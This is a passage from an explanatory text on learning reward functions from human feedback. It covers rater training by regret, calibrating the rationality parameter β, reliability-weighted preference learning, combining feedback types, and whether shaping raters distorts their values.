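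The same method had learned good rewards from people trained to use regret. The researchers suggest it had learned an advantage function, which also works as a reward. If so, a designer whose method assumes partial return may sometimes be better off with raters who don't judge by partial return.

Regret training did not carry over to the new spaceship game. Raters trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to judge the score they had learned (4.6 against 6.0 on a scale of ability). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that learning regret and then a second game tired the raters, though 2.4 is still close to the "very easy" end of the scale. They also point out that untrained raters already followed regret in 73% of their answers, which left less room for improvement. This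 explanation seems at least as good. They suggest teaching regret as a quick intuition instead of a calculation.

Rewording the question had the weakest effect, and the regret wording barely changed the answers. In the game with chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers towards regret instead of its target. Other wordings might do better, since the researchers chose theirs by voting among themselves.

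These studies have only nine or ten people per group, so one unusual rater can matter a great deal, and the tests treat about 50 answers from the same person as independent. The studies compare learned rewards by inspecting graphs, without a significance test. In two rows of the table, the learned reward improved even though the raters' fit to regret fell slightly, so better conformity can't fully explain the better rewards.

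The trained groups also answered a question that named the score they had learned, so their results combine the effects of training and wording. Sessions with training took about twice as long, and the researchers paid $7.50 per person in the training experiment, compared with $3.75 in the question experiment. They did not test whether spending the extra money on more answers from untrained people would have worked as well.

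### Estimating how a person rates

The alternative is to find out how people rate and build that into the method. The delivery study did this by fitting separate weights to a clip's start value, partial return and end value. Most methods estimate something narrower, the β of the logistic choice rule.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate β in a calibration phase. They give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback based on it, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. They then use this β to learn an unknown reward from the same person. In simulated grids, when the person was careless, this did much better than assuming β = 1.

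Guessing β too high did more harm than guessing it too low. Suppose someone in a hurry is careless (β = 0.1) and takes the long route 23% of the time. After one such trip, a learner that assumes β = 1 considers the person 153 times as likely to be indifferent as to be in a hurry. With the right β, the ratio is only 1.4. But if a careful person (β = 1) takes the short route, a learner that assumes β = 0.1 still updates in the right direction, multiplying the odds that they are in a hurry by 1.3 instead of 2.6.

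Skalse and Abate found that an error in β was harmless, but they assumed unlimited data and a learner that could rescale the reward to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had five pieces of feedback and 1,000 candidate rewards. A single rescaling also can't correct both errors when a learner combines two kinds of feedback whose β values are wrong by different factors.

Fitting β can also help with errors that aren't random. In the simulations, it improved learning from people who were short-sighted or who noticed only the most intense moments. It made no difference for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

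A single β also hides differences between people and between questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that give each rater their own β or let it vary with the context. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates β for each teacher and weighs it against the cost of asking that teacher.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β separately for each comparison and lowers it when the choice looks biased. For example, a rater might prefer a doctor's answer that relies only on having seen "asthma" on the chart, which suggests anchoring on the first piece of information. At β = 0.25, a lead of 2 predicts a 62% preference instead of 88%, so the learner infers less from the choice. The method depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as a bias.

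Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability without a calibration phase. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true answer (first, second or tie). For each rater, the program keeps a table of probabilities for giving each answer when each of the three is true. It guesses the true answers from the votes, updates the tables to fit those guesses, and repeats until the estimates settle. Comparisons whose estimated answer is a tie drop out. The rest go into DPO with a weight that depends on agreement:

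agreement = 1 − H, where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

weight = ½[tanh(agreement / λ) + 1]

Here p is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one of the two replies, leaving out ties, and λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With five equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a three-to-two split gives an agreement of 0.03 and a weight of 0.51, while a unanimous vote gives an agreement of 1 and a weight of 0.88. The weight never falls below one half, so an evenly split comparison keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report that their method beat standard baselines on alignment benchmarks.

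The method assumes one true answer, so it is risky when raters mean different things by their ratings. Suppose five people compare the first steps of the short and middle routes. Three count only the reward inside the clip and answer "tie", while two judge by regret and choose the short route. If the same split recurs across many pairs, the program will probably treat "tie" as the true answer, mark the other two raters as unreliable and discard the comparisons, including the only answers that showed which route to take.

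### Combining several kinds of feedback

People can also give several kinds of feedback, in the hope that the weaknesses of one kind don't affect the others. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds in ten simulated environments, using a program to generate all the feedback. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between such groups.

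Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many of the environments. Descriptions generally did best and held up better when the researchers added errors. A learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to the learner's performance. In one walking task, learners came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one.

Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for a simulated running robot, but no better than a single kind did on average for a two-legged walker. Weighting the more certain models more heavily did not reliably fix this.

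The experiment doesn't test what happens when different kinds of feedback carry different meanings. In the main setup, the program derived both ratings and comparisons from the discounted reward inside the clip. Real people might praise correct actions but compare clips by regret. Some mixtures are safe. For example, averaging the true reward with the optimal advantage gives the three routes totals of −1.5, −3.5 and −7.5, so the robot still takes the short one. But averaging the true reward with constant praise of +1 per step gives every route a total of 0, so the robot can't choose between them.

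Which kind of feedback to ask for depends partly on how careful the person is. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β, even when both kinds of feedback had the same β. A careless demonstrator chooses among many paths and often picks one that reveals little, but a designer can limit a comparison to two paths that distinguish between hypotheses.

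*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that comparisons can rule out more reward functions than demonstrations or corrections can, because a comparison may involve paths that start in different places. But the start values of such paths don't cancel, so this extra information is also more sensitive to whether raters judge by partial return or by regret.

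Ghosal and colleagues tested real people, but only seven. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards, using slippery controls that made demonstrating difficult. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made no difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner selected the type of feedback, because a learner that overestimates the value of demonstrations selects them too often.

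Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting answers that mean different things and combining them. In the earlier gamble, raters who follow partial return would show how they rank the outcomes, and raters who follow regret would show whether the gamble was worth taking. A designer could collect both kinds of answers and fit each with its own formula. Nobody has tested this.

### Does influencing raters distort what they want?

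One objection to training raters is that the learner will pick up the designer's views instead of theirs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that training changes only how raters express their reward function in their answers, not the reward function itself.

In their experiments this was true almost by design, because the raters had learned the rewards in dollars and had no reason to apply their own wishes. The experiments therefore can't show whether training would leave a person's own values unchanged. One reason for doubt, given by Ghafouri and colleagues, is that people often construct a preference while answering. If a person has no stable preference beforehand, the wording helps to create one, and there is no fixed reward function for training to leave unchanged.

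They accept that constructed preferences can still be useful. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a designer can defensibly treat that as a weak preference for A. They object to learning from variation that comes from how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues produce such variation on purpose, but pair each wording with a formula meant to interpret the answers. The answers could be misread if somebody later reuses them with another formula, so a data set should record the question raters were asked and the training they received.

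On a seven-point scale of how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, raters trained in the delivery game averaged 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Someone who follows a rule they only half accept may still provide accurate data, but a designer shouldn't present those answers as that person's considered judgement. In Coyne's terms, this matters little if raters stand in for the designers, but much more if they are supposed to have authority of their own.

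Not trying to influence raters isn't neutral either, because every task has to ask them some question. The plain "Which path do you prefer?" produced answers that matched regret more closely than they matched partial return.

Dandekar and colleagues propose a test for whether showing raters how the learner behaves is honest calibration or manipulation. The practice is calibration if the examples represent the learner's actual behaviour, and manipulation if somebody has selected them to steer the answers, for example by hiding failures. They recommend telling raters about known limitations and, when training alternates with rating, regularly showing unfiltered examples from the latest policy. The two videos in their driving study could not both have passed the test, since they presented the same car as a good driver and as a bad one.

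Representative examples can still mislead. Ideally, raters' beliefs would reflect what the learner will be able to do after training, and an early policy may perform far worse than that. In Dandekar and colleagues' simulation, underestimating a capable learner was especially harmful. Accurate footage of an early policy's crashes could lead raters to underestimate the learner unless the designer also explains how much improvement to expect.

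The test also doesn't cover teaching people how to score a clip. The people who learned partial return received no false information about the van, so the relevant check for them is whether the method interprets their answers by the rule they learned.

### The cost of not knowing the true reward

Nearly all the evidence for either strategy comes from tasks with a known reward. In a real project, the true reward is unknown, so the designer can't calculate regret or partial return to measure directly whether trained raters are following the rule. Raters can practise on a game with known rewards, but the spaceship experiment shows that success in one game doesn't guarantee success in the next.

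Calibration has the same weakness. It assumes that people make the same kinds of error when pursuing an assigned reward as when pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations suggest that whether this holds depends on the kind of error. The best β stayed much the same across reward functions for short-sighted people but varied widely for over-optimistic ones. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that in some settings it may be hard to get people to adopt an assigned reward at all.

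Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate a rater's reward from the rater's habits. A designer who skips calibration and estimates both together from ordinary answers therefore can't tell them apart from those answers alone. For example, a person who loses 1 per step and has β = 1 picks each route as often as a person who gains 1 per step but has β = −1, meaning they tend to choose what they like least. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, because the two explanations always predict the same choices.

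Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead the learner to act very badly. They conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about what counts as a good choice for the person, because observation alone can't supply them. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it rules out the second person in this example. But it doesn't settle whether a real rater who prefers the middle route wants a longer trip or has misjudged its length.
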